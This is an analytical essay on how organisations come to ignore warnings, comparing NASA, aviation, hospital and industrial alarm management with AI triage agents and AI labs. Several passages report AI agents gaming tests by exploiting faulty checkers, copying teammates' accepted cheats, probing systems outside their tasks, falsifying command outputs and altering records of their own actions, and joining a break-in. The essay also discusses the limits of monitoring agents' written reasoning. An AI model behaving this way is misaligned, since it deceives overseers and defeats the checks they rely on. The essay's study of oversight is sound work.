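Training can change what an agent does even when nobody gives it a target in words. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Canale used this method on a small triage model and published the scores for its verdicts:

| | Model closes the alert | Model sends it to an analyst |
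|---|---|---|
| Harmless alert | +1 | 0 |
| Real attack | −1 | +0.5 |

If an alert has a probability *p* of being real, the average scores are:

closing: (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

sending to an analyst: (1 − p) × 0 + p × 0.5 = 0.5p

Closing therefore scores higher whenever *p* is below 0.4. A model that maximized its average score would close an alert with a 39 per cent chance of being a real attack. A missed attack counts only 1.5 times as much as a needless review, although the scores look cautious because they punish missed attacks and reward escalating them. For closing to score higher only when the chance of an attack is below 1 per cent, a missed attack would have to count 99 times as much as a needless review.

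The model first learned from labelled examples that left out ten types of attack, and then wrongly closed 36 per cent of 83 alerts from those unfamiliar types. Reinforcement learning raised that figure in all six runs, to between 43 and 86 per cent. Wrongful closures of familiar attacks also rose, from 11 per cent to between 14 and 34 per cent. A second round of learning from labelled examples reduced wrongful closures of unfamiliar attacks to 13 per cent.

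This is the most direct evidence that training can make a triage agent dismiss more real alerts, but it doesn't show that the scores were the reason. In another run, the model had seen every attack type and initially closed 27 per cent of attack alerts. Reinforcement learning reduced that share to 16 per cent. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times as large gave mixed results, partly because the training method rescaled scores within each group of attempts, which often cancelled the increase. Canale treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

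OpenAI found a related pattern when it investigated the models behind the Hugging Face break-in. Some training tasks had missing tools or other faults, and models sometimes completed them by probing and exploiting parts of the computer system outside the task. The scoring program rewarded them for completing the task. When OpenAI later reviewed the models' written reasoning, it found that this kind of probing had increased during one of the training runs that produced the model mainly responsible for the break-in. Other forms of cheating had also become more common.

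The reward had the same effect as a safe shuttle landing. It depended only on whether the attempt succeeded, so each success made the next departure from the rules more likely, without any manager having to approve it. The increase in this behaviour doesn't by itself prove that the rewards caused it, because a model also becomes more capable during training and may find more ways around an obstacle. OpenAI adds that the line between acceptable and unacceptable shortcuts is hard to draw, since developers sometimes want a model to find an unexpected one.

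Faulty tasks seem to have mattered in the later tests too. ExploitGym, the hacking test that the agents were taking, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. A triage agent could face a similar difficulty if it had to decide on an alert without the logs that would settle it. If it earns no reward for answering "uncertain", confidently dismissing the alert may be the easiest way to finish. This comparison is an inference, because OpenAI's models were not triaging alerts.

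### Accepted shortcuts that spread between agents

Most of Vaid's 17 experiments tested what agents do after seeing a teammate cheat. The experiments involved 20,111 agents running on six commercial models, although most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work.

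When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the agents that then saw them, about a third, still cheated. Agents that see a cheat seem to learn both that cheating is allowed and how to do it, and a rejection corrects only the first of these.

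The effect could continue after the first task. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, although the new record was empty. The figure was 32 per cent for agents whose first record had also been empty. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. However, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

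Warnings worked best when they came early. After an honest teammate warned them about the faulty test, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent if the system had already accepted it. The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model tested, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The change was also much faster than the drift at NASA, since an agent could go from obeying a rule to breaking it after reading a single file.

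Google DeepMind researchers saw shortcuts spread among AI agents, though they had not planted any. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes their case study, in which 100 agents tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a library that all the agents could read. The agents had properly solved 37 of the conjectures when one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. Within half an hour, agents had used false proofs to claim they had solved the other 34.

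Nine of the 100 agents cheated willingly, and five more cheated after first refusing. One of those five reasoned that the threat of punishment "now appears to be a bluff", because others had cheated without consequences. This is close to how people normalize deviance, since the agent took the absence of a penalty as evidence that the rule would not be enforced. But the agents also had a strong incentive to cheat, because each problem went permanently to the first agent to submit an accepted proof.

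Another 24 agents, a quarter of the total, objected. Some checked the false proofs, warned the others or asked the organisers to cancel the credit. They could not remove a proof from the library or reopen a problem. Their complaints were in effect alerts, but they went to a feedback channel that nobody monitored during the run, and the researchers read them only afterwards. The remaining 62 agents never noticed the cheating.

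In a security centre, old case notes could act like the shared library. If one agent wrongly closes an alert and records it as "benign", another may find the note while investigating a similar alert and close that one too. The second agent would not be breaking any rule, since reading earlier cases is normal practice, whereas Vaid's agents copied something their instructions expressly forbade. Reliance on mistaken closures could therefore spread more easily than cheating, or less easily if agents check the evidence behind them. Neither experiment shows which is more likely.

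### Whether dismissals grow over time

Tests by Tsegai and colleagues and by Canale show that triage agents can dismiss many real alerts, and that some designs dismiss far fewer. Canale's training runs show that reinforcement learning can make agents wrongly dismiss more unfamiliar attacks. The evidence that agents copy accepted shortcuts, or stop following a rule when nobody enforces it, comes from programming and mathematics rather than alert triage. No published study seems to have followed one language-model agent over months of work to see whether it comes to dismiss more real alerts.

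The closest study is a test on real alerts from a large company. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that follows written triage rules and revises them by comparing its decisions with those of human analysts. For each of four kinds of alert, the agent developed its rules on 100 earlier alerts and then handled 150 later ones. During development, the researchers accepted a set of rules only if it escalated every alert that the analysts had escalated. *REFINE* thus puts a firm limit on missed alerts, rather than on time as Zhao and colleagues do.

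The limit did not always hold for later alerts. REFINE escalated everything it should have in three of the four groups, but in the fourth it caught only 80.7 per cent. Other methods that revised their own instructions caught 49 to 58 per cent in that group. One later set contained only 19 threats and another only five, so a perfect score on either would be weak evidence. The test also compares only two periods, so it can show that rules go out of date but not whether an agent gradually becomes more willing to dismiss alerts.

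When REFINE's performance slips, it builds new rules from the analysts' latest decisions and discards the older examples. This makes sense because a threat that the company has since blocked may no longer need attention. But if the analysts have become used to dismissing some real alerts, the new rules will dismiss them too, and a comparison with the analysts' decisions will not count them as misses.

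## Organisational safeguards

Organisations have tried to correct teams' habits by changing who has to prove what, who can stop the work and who else can examine the records. Better triage software won't correct those habits if the same people still judge its results.

### Pausing unless a warning is false

OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to a hacking test on 27 June 2026, and the test continued. Under a rule the company announced that August, work can continue after a serious warning only if staff rule the warning out.

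Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated monitors inspect a model's internal activity, its actions and any reasoning it writes down. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something worrying. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the flag is false, so an hour could pass between detection and pause.

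As OpenAI words it, the rule covers only alerts that page staff, though Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes it as covering every alert from the new monitors. The monitoring is mandatory whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or testing. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used to run the monitored models.

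A rule that pauses work whenever staff cannot quickly clear a flag will also cause needless pauses. Suppose the monitors send staff 100 flags a month, two of which are real, and staff can clear 90 per cent of the false ones within half an hour. They will pause work about 12 times, ten of them needlessly. Each remaining flag has about a 17 per cent chance of being real, up from 2 per cent before the check. Pausing is worthwhile if acting on a real flag would avoid a loss more than about six times the loss caused by a pause. If staff can clear only half of the false flags in that time, they will pause work 51 times, and the avoided loss must be more than about 25 times as large. How much the rule disrupts work therefore depends heavily on how quickly staff can investigate.

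The number of flags could be large. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents that September. Spending half an hour on each of 20,000 incidents would take 10,000 hours, more than five years' work for one person. Presumably only some of those incidents would have triggered a page.

The rule is most likely to weaken through how staff interpret "false". The alert of 27 June was accurate because agents were probing the network, so under the new rule a page about it should have led to a pause. But a responder who thought probing was normal in a hacking test might have called the flag a false positive and let the test continue. Staff who dislike pauses could also come to accept weaker evidence as conclusive, without anyone changing the rule.

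OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company expanded the monitoring after studying this incident, so the estimate is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different one. The estimate also omits how many false pages the system would have sent in the same weeks. Agents had reached the internet about 76 hours before they first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers, so a page "more than a day" ahead might still have come two days after they got online. OpenAI's staff also received an alert two weeks before the breach. An earlier page would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, so the rule about pausing probably matters more than the estimate.

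Monitoring written reasoning is also limited because the reasoning does not always reflect a model's real aims, according to research at Anthropic and elsewhere reported by Fortune. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's training jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Because the training stop is automatic, staff cannot talk themselves into letting the job continue, though they can still decide to restart it.

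OpenAI's escalation plan addresses the warnings that were not passed on in May and June. It will list behaviour that staff must escalate, such as unauthorised coordination between agents, and the response required at each level of severity. It will also name the teams that must take part and say who can pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. Restart approval matters because OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July without dealing with what the agents had been trying to do. OpenAI described most of this as work still to be done.

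OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. NASA's flight reviews also required written reasons for flying, and the reasons for launching STS-113 were poor, so a safety case needs a reviewer with the power to reject it.

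### An authority outside the schedule

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and alone could waive them. The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently check that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this arrangement, the managers who needed STS-113 to fly on time could not have downgraded the foam loss to an "action" themselves.

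NASA set up the authority under its chief engineer, who gave experienced engineers personal responsibility for the standards in their field. In 2006 it moved to a system that ran through the engineering organisations at its field centres. This system was less independent of the programmes than the Board had asked for, because the centres also worked on the programmes they were checking.

The authority was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declined to endorse the launch of STS-121 because foam might still come off parts of the tank. The agency's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and the flight returned safely. The authority could not stop the launch, but this was a clear improvement on the night before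 Challenger's launch, because the objection reached the person who made the decision and he had to take responsibility for rejecting it.

NASA flew 22 more shuttle missions after Columbia and lost none. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 flights without a loss would still have been about two in three, so this record is very weak evidence about whether the authority made flights safer.

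A body with authority over anomalies depends on people reporting them, as a near miss in 2013 showed. During a spacewalk that July, water filled much of astronaut Luca Parmitano's helmet and could have drowned him. Water had appeared in the same helmet a week earlier, and the team had blamed a leaking drink bag. NASA's *International Space Station (ISS) EVA Suit Water Intrusion High Visibility Close Call* (2013) found that staff had normalized small amounts of water in helmets. Flight controllers had also been reluctant to open an anomaly report because they thought the process took too much work.

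The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, has a better record. The Navy created it after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, and it keeps technical and safety authority separate from the managers who run submarine projects. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and only one since, Scorpion, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Better designs must explain some of the improvement, but the drop in losses is large, and the programme has lasted for decades.

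OpenAI has no close equivalent. Its Safety Advisory Group assesses models and safeguards but makes recommendations to the company's leaders, while a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. The research team has the most to lose from a pause, and it helps decide whether a serious flag is false.

### Six days of outside investigation

People inside a company may miss a warning because they have come to see it as normal. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let in two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, the three researchers worked for six days and produced a 91-page report.

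The investigators had unusually good access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and arranged conversations with staff. They took no payment. Their findings also changed the accepted explanation of the attack. OpenAI's report describes agents trying to steal answers to their test, but the investigators found that agents had worked out a general way to cheat within four hours. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting their cheating.

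This matters for safeguards because a company that believed the first explanation might just hide the answers better. The agents had also tried to alter records of their own actions, and more than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained deliberately false command outputs, though all of these were easily spotted tests. A monitor that relies on such records may become unreliable.

The main criticism of the investigation is its narrow scope. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack, but not the safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. Nearly all of their data came from 7 to 13 July. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, objects that agents took full control of a research cluster after 13 July and that OpenAI has said little about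 it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the public evidence could not rule out that agents had set up hidden copies of themselves, although he doubted that they had.

Under the terms, the three researchers could describe what the agents did on the message board but not why staff had let it continue in May and June, which is the most important question for anyone studying normalization. They also used GPT-5.6 Sol to help read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack, and they acknowledged that they could not rule out that it had misled them.

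The Columbia Board worked for nearly seven months with a staff of more than 120, and its findings about NASA's management were among its most important. NASA's administrator appointed the board and loosened its terms only after members of Congress complained, so it was not fully independent at the start. Barkett and colleagues want a body more like the NTSB, which investigates without the regulator's or the industry's control and publishes its findings in full. They also want outside evaluators whose access does not depend on a developer's cooperation. OpenAI could have refused METR and Redwood access or given them less of it.

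### Objections and near misses

People inside an organisation often know about a problem before an outside body does, since outside bodies usually arrive after the damage. Barkett and colleagues propose that organisations record these people's safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them up a chain separate from the managers under pressure to deliver. A written answer makes it harder to leave an objection out of a summary, as happened with the O-ring temperatures. It also records reasons that a later reviewer can compare with what happened.

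The procedure can't address concerns that people don't raise. During Columbia's last flight, the NASA engineer Rodney Rocha wrote a strongly worded e-mail about the need for pictures of the wing but did not send it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command. An organisation can also answer every objection and change nothing, so counting how often objections alter a decision would be a better test of the procedure than counting replies.

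Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its own researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model gave up on tasks less easily, and OpenAI had to weigh that benefit against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The delay came two months after a very public failure, when researchers' concerns probably had more influence than usual. It is harder to say whether they will have as much influence after a year without such a failure.

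Near-miss reporting collects warnings that nobody has yet raised as objections. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

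The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, tries to close that gap. Pilots, controllers and others send their reports to NASA instead of the aviation regulator. NASA removes their names, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar system for AI, which they describe as anonymous. The aviation system is confidential rather than anonymous, which is useful because its staff can call a reporter with questions before they remove the name.

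Voluntary reports can reveal a hazard but not how common it is. They also tend to miss whatever staff have stopped noticing, so a team that has normalized an alert will probably not report it as a near miss. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US health department, found that hospitals' systems had captured only about 14 per cent of the harm that Medicare patients suffered. Staff often had not thought of a harmful event as something to report.

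AI companies have started to build such systems. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026 with six reports from the previous six months, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose unwanted model behaviour. Fried and Sabin (2026) add in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. Either the framework or the internal process could have given the team that saw the message board in May a way to report it. But the disclosures are voluntary, and the six published cases do not show how many the company saw.

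### Whether careful habits cause safety

Some organisations run dangerous operations for years with very few accidents. In the 1980s researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, and called them high-reliability organisations. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe's *Managing the Unexpected* (2001) describes five habits of such organisations. They look for small failures, resist simple explanations, stay close to daily operations, prepare to recover from mistakes, and let the person who knows most make the decision, whatever their rank.

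Weick, Sutcliffe and a colleague give the example of a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day they commended the sailor at a ceremony. His mistake had caused an expensive disruption, but the commendation showed everyone on deck that he had been right to report it.

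It is much less certain that these habits produce the safety. Researchers chose the organisations for their good records, so the studies could not show how many others had the same habits and still had accidents. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes a series of close calls behind one of the best records, the absence of any accidental nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American radar station reported a missile launched from Cuba after a test tape was confused with real tracking data. Sagan argues that organisations with a reputation to protect often fail to learn from such events.

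Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) add in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that reliability and safety are different. Every part of a system can do its job while the whole remains dangerous. NASA's reviews before Challenger were reliable in this sense, because reviewers held them, signed them and passed them on as the rules required.

Some hospitals have tried to adopt the habits deliberately, which is a slightly better test. Muething, Goudie and colleagues (2012), in *Quality Improvement Initiative to Reduce Serious Safety Events and Improve Patient Safety Culture*, report that serious safety events at Cincinnati Children's Hospital fell by two-thirds during such a programme, from 0.9 to 0.3 per 10,000 adjusted patient-days. But the study had no comparison hospital, and the programme included training, new leadership routines and better investigations,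 so it can't show which of them helped.

### Hospitals that cut their alarms

Alarm-reduction programmes are easier to measure, and some have cut alarms sharply. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen, Covelle and colleagues, 2014) describes a trial at Boston Medical Center. The hospital widened the default heart-rate limits on one unit and removed many low-level warnings that stopped by themselves. It upgraded the remaining heart-rate alarms to a level that required a nurse to respond. Audible alarms fell by 89 per cent, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000.

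The unit recorded no harm from missed heart problems, and emergency calls for patients in cardiac or respiratory arrest fell by half. The fall in calls is weak evidence of improvement because a single unit has few such emergencies. If four had fallen to two over equal periods, for example, chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable about a third of the time. The fall still suggests that removing nearly nine in ten alarms had not caused obvious serious harm.

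Staff can also reduce alarms without silencing important ones by maintaining the equipment. A bone marrow transplant unit at Cincinnati Children's replaced sensors daily, reviewed each patient's limits and took patients off monitors they no longer needed. *A Team-Based Approach to Reducing Cardiac Monitor Alarms* (Dandoy, Davies and colleagues, 2014) reports that the median number of daily alarms per patient fell from 180 to 40 as staff followed these steps more consistently.

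The most useful evidence on patient outcomes comes from a hospital that added monitors but set them to sound rarely. *Impact of Pulse Oximetry Surveillance on Rescue Events and Intensive Care Unit Transfers* (Taenzer, Pyke and colleagues, 2010) describes an orthopaedic unit where the alarm sounded only when blood oxygen fell to 80 per cent, well below the usual limit. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care fell from 5.6 to 2.9 per 1,000 patient-days. Comparison units did not improve, so a general trend in the hospital is an unlikely explanation. The result supports continuous monitoring with few alarms, although it can't separate the benefit of the monitors from that of the quiet settings.

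Programmes to reduce alarms do not always work. In a randomised trial at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, staff on some units discussed the patients with the most alarms at daily safety meetings. Alarms fell for those patients, but not significantly for the units as a whole.

These hospitals set out to reduce alarm fatigue, so their programmes did not test normalization directly. But the Boston programme removed alarms that nobody acted on and required staff to respond to the rest, which gives staff fewer chances to get into the habit of ignoring alarms.

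### A name for every action

AI agents take too many actions for companies to review one by one. Eric Brandwine of Amazon argues that people asked to approve agents' actions soon stop paying attention, and he proposes "accountability end to end" instead. The Next Web reports that every agent at Amazon has its own identity, and that the logs record both the agent that took an action and the named person it acted for. Whoever deploys an agent must answer for any outage its scripts cause, even if nobody approved the scripts. Brandwine says the aim is for people to think about how they deploy agents without becoming afraid to use them.

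Many of the agents in OpenAI's tests used the same credential for the package server, so the credential alone could not identify which agent had done what. The proposal's separate identities would make that much easier to trace. Responsibility for the whole deployment also requires one careful decision at the start, while a person can still choose what the agent may access, instead of hundreds of hurried ones later.

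Knowing who deployed an agent won't prevent it from deleting a customer's only copy of a database, or bring the data back. Amazon therefore combines named responsibility with fixed bans on destructive actions and limits on each agent's access. Requiring approval would still make sense for actions that nobody can undo. If 20 of an agent's 1,000 actions are irreversible, a reviewer who sees only those 20 is much more likely to read them properly than one who sees all 1,000.

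Responsibility also motivates people only when somebody notices the harm. An owner may hear about an outage within minutes but never learn that the agent wrongly closed an alert. Owners who expect blame also have a reason not to report near misses, a problem the aviation system solves by waiving penalties. An organisation could hold owners responsible for fixing their agents' mistakes while protecting those who report early. Brandwine offers no figures on how his approach affects accidents or reporting.

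IBM has criticised keeping humans in the loop as "liability laundering", because a reviewer with no real control can end up taking the blame. Similarly, a named owner who deploys an agent built by another team, with permissions set by a third, may be accountable for behaviour they could neither predict nor stop.

NASA could already identify who made the decisions that led to the Challenger disaster, because Lawrence Mulloy waived the launch constraint before each flight. Barkett and colleagues therefore argue that new rules, compliance requirements or accountability mechanisms are unlikely to be enough on their own. Normalization works through people who follow the rules, so an organisation can absorb a new requirement, such as an extra review or signature, into the same routine.

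That argument is persuasive about rules that only add a step, but less so about other rules. Several of Barkett and colleagues' own proposals are rules, including the written answers to objections. Rules that stop work by default, or that give someone not bound by the schedule the power to stop it, do more than add paperwork. They take longer to absorb, though people can still absorb them by redefining their terms.

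OpenAI's 30-minute rule will show whether that happens. Suppose staff clear 80 per cent of serious flags in its first month and 98 per cent a year later. The increase, like a rising approval rate, could mean that the flags have become easier to check or that staff now treat weaker evidence as conclusive. To find out, someone who is not responsible for the training schedule would have to reopen a sample of the cleared flags and judge whether the evidence would have been good enough in the first month.

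## Technical safeguards

A reviewer can reopen a dismissed alert only if the system has kept it, along with the evidence and the reason for dismissing it. Refineries and chemical plants have had written guidance on keeping such records since 1999, and much of it would also work for a security team or an AI company. But records don't show which dismissals were wrong, so a team also needs ways to test its judgement.

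### The alarm-management cycle

Two documents shape most industrial practice. EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems*, is a guideline from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, now in its fourth edition (2024). ISA-18.2 is a standard that the International Society of Automation published in 2009 and revised in 2016. Dunn and Sands write in *Alarm management questions that everyone asks* (2020) that a plant can build a good programme on either, though both co-chair the committee behind ISA-18.2.

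The standard describes a cycle of ten stages. Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect* explains them, and four tasks do most to stop people from getting used to an alarm:

1. Staff justify each alarm. A team from operations, maintenance and safety asks whether it signals something abnormal and whether an operator has to act on it. If no action is needed, there should be no alarm. The team records the consequence of ignoring each alarm, the right response and the time available in a master database.
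2. Operators silence alarms only for a limited time. An operator can "shelve" a distracting alarm, which then returns after a fixed period.
3. Someone approves and records each change. Nobody alters a limit or a priority without a review, and an alarm that is out of service needs a named approver and a reason.
4. The plant measures how the alarm system performs and periodically audits the way staff manage it.

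An alarm's priority depends on how bad the consequences would be and how quickly the operator must act. *Control Room Management Issues* (Maynard, 2012) reproduces an example from API RP 1167, which covers pipelines. In it, an alarm gets top priority if the operator has less than five minutes to prevent a major or severe consequence. Priority does not depend on how often the alarm has been false, so a long run of harmless alarms is not a reason to lower it.

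The master database also preserves the original limits, so staff can compare them with the settings in the running system and find, for example, that someone has changed a limit from 10 to 99.99. Investigators of the Guam crash had no such record, because nobody had documented the agreement to block the altitude warnings.

These checks must continue even if the alarm system works well at first. ISA (2022) warns that an alarm system can deteriorate as sensors and operating conditions change, or when nobody enforces the rules on changes. It says auditors must check the numbers and also judge whether procedures such as change approval work.

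### The numerical targets

*De-mystifying Alarm Management Standards*, a paper from Honeywell, which sells alarm software, sets out the targets in the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 and the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191.

| Measure | Target | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator in ten minutes | About 1, and at most about 2 | ISA-18.2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | ISA-18.2 |
| Time spent in an alarm flood | Under 1% | ISA-18.2 |
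| Share of alarms from the ten most frequent | 1% to 5% at most | ISA-18.2 |
| Alarms active for 24 hours or more | Fewer than 5 on any day | ISA-18.2 |
| Alarms that switch on and off repeatedly | 0 | ISA-18.2 |
| Low, medium and high priority | About 80%, 15% and 5% | ISA-18.2 |
| Suppressions outside approved methods | 0 | ISA-18.2 |
| Changes to alarm settings outside approved methods | 0 | ISA-18.2 |
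| Shelved alarms, excluding maintenance | Fewer than 30 at a site with over 1,000 configured alarms | EEMUA 191 |

The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) defines a flood as a period that begins with more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five. The pipeline document that Maynard describes uses the same thresholds and puts the highest manageable load at about 300 alarms a day, or 2,100 a week. On the Washington Metro, track circuits alone set off thousands of alarms a week, enough to nearly reach or exceed that limit.

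A plant can meet the target of zero unauthorised alarm suppressions by authorising every request. Similarly, NASA's booster manager had the authority to waive the launch constraint before each flight. The EEMUA limit on shelved alarms is harder to meet by approving requests, because it includes alarms shelved with approval.

### Whether following the standards helps

Experiments suggest that alarm-rate targets are cautious. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes two studies at Louisiana State University. In the first, students on a pipeline simulator responded equally fast to one, two, five or ten alarms in ten minutes and slowed only at 20. An abstract of the work, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, recommends no more than one alarm a minute, ten times the preferred rate in ISA-18.2.

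In the second study, professional operators faced 15 to 30 alarms every ten minutes for an hour. They took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and nearly 26 at the highest. Thirty alarms at 26 seconds each take 13 minutes to handle, so a queue formed. The operators kept up with the important alarms by spending less time on minor ones. But they had nothing else to do, whereas operators at work also have to run the plant.

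Operators seem to need longer for each alarm in a realistic emergency. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, cite video recordings of simulator training in which operators took about 49 seconds per alarm. If operators should be busy no more than 80 per cent of the time, they can handle about one alarm a minute, which supports the limit of ten alarms in ten minutes.

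Few plants met that limit. Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 operator consoles and found that about a third achieved the target for normal running, but none stayed within ten alarms in every ten-minute period. Twenty-four had more than 100 alarms in a ten-minute period at least once. The 37 consoles were probably better than average, because companies had more data from their well-run consoles. They found few, if any, strong links between the average alarm rate and any single feature of a console or its management, and concluded that there was "no silver bullet".

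It is harder to show that fewer alarms make a plant safer. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* reports a test in which 11 operators from a Canadian ethylene plant dealt with a simulated compressor failure. They also had to discover that a valve shown as closed on the screen was open, a fault much like the one at Milford Haven. Some runs produced about 250 alarms, while in others the system hid all but about five.

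Operators found the work much easier with five alarms. But the amount of gas burned off before they identified the faulty valve was about the same, which suggests they didn't find it much sooner. Software that automated most of the routine shutdown steps did reduce the gas burned. The article concludes with a claim of 35 to 70 per cent improvements, but this covers the alarms and the software together, so it overstates what the alarm changes achieved alone.

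Removing alarms can also do harm. Stanton et al., in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, reviewed published evidence and found that alarm reduction had worked less well than expected, apparently because it deprived operators of information. Dunn and Sands report that a well-known consultancy "rationalized critical alarms out of existence" at a company where one of them had worked, which led to reportable incidents.

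Their financial case for alarm management is weak evidence. They imagine a company that spends up to $200,000 and saves about $4.5 million, assuming that better alarms would prevent 70 per cent of avoidable losses. There is fair evidence that the cycle makes an operator's work manageable. The Guam crash makes it plausible that strict control of suppressions prevents accidents, but none of these studies tested this.

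### Suppressions with an owner and an expiry date

If a suppression has a time limit, the alert comes back even when everybody has forgotten about it, and somebody has to decide again to keep it silent. Without a limit, the alert stays silent until somebody remembers to restore it.

To make that decision properly, the next person needs to know who silenced the alert and why. For a company that excludes its backup server from an alert about large file transfers, the record might look like this:

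| Field | Entry | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Transfers from the backup server to the archive, 1–3 a.m. | Hiding a theft by day or to another address |
| Owner | The engineer who runs the backups | Having nobody to ask |
| Reason | Logs confirm that the nightly copy caused the last 30 alerts | Treating a lack of harm as proof |
| Expiry | 90 days | Forgetting the suppression |
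| Early end | Any change to the server or the archive | Keeping an exception after its reason has gone |

Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) describes a control system that lets operators enter a reason when they suppress an alarm and shows an icon whenever hidden alarms exist. Without the icon, an operator on the next shift might think the lack of visible alarms means nothing is wrong.

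Expiry dates on suppressed alerts create review work, and when there are too many, renewing them becomes routine. A team with 1,000 suppressions that each last 90 days must review about 11 a day, which takes nearly two hours at ten minutes each. A busy team will be tempted to renew them all at once. The team could let low-risk suppressions last longer and require a second person to approve any repeat renewal of a high-risk one.

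The record should also show when the suppression first began. Each renewal of a 30-day suppression would look short, but thirty renewals add up to about two and a half years, as long as the block at Guam lasted. Honeywell reports that American pipeline rules require operators to audit inhibited alarms every month. Such a rule would have produced about 30 reviews at Guam, but it might still have failed, since the evaluators who noticed the block classed it as "informational".

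### Logs that the people and agents cannot alter

These records are useful only if the people and agents they describe cannot rewrite them. In the Siemens system, operators can add a comment below an earlier one but cannot overwrite it. The paper also recommends that software automatically log who changed a setting, when they changed it, and the old and new values.

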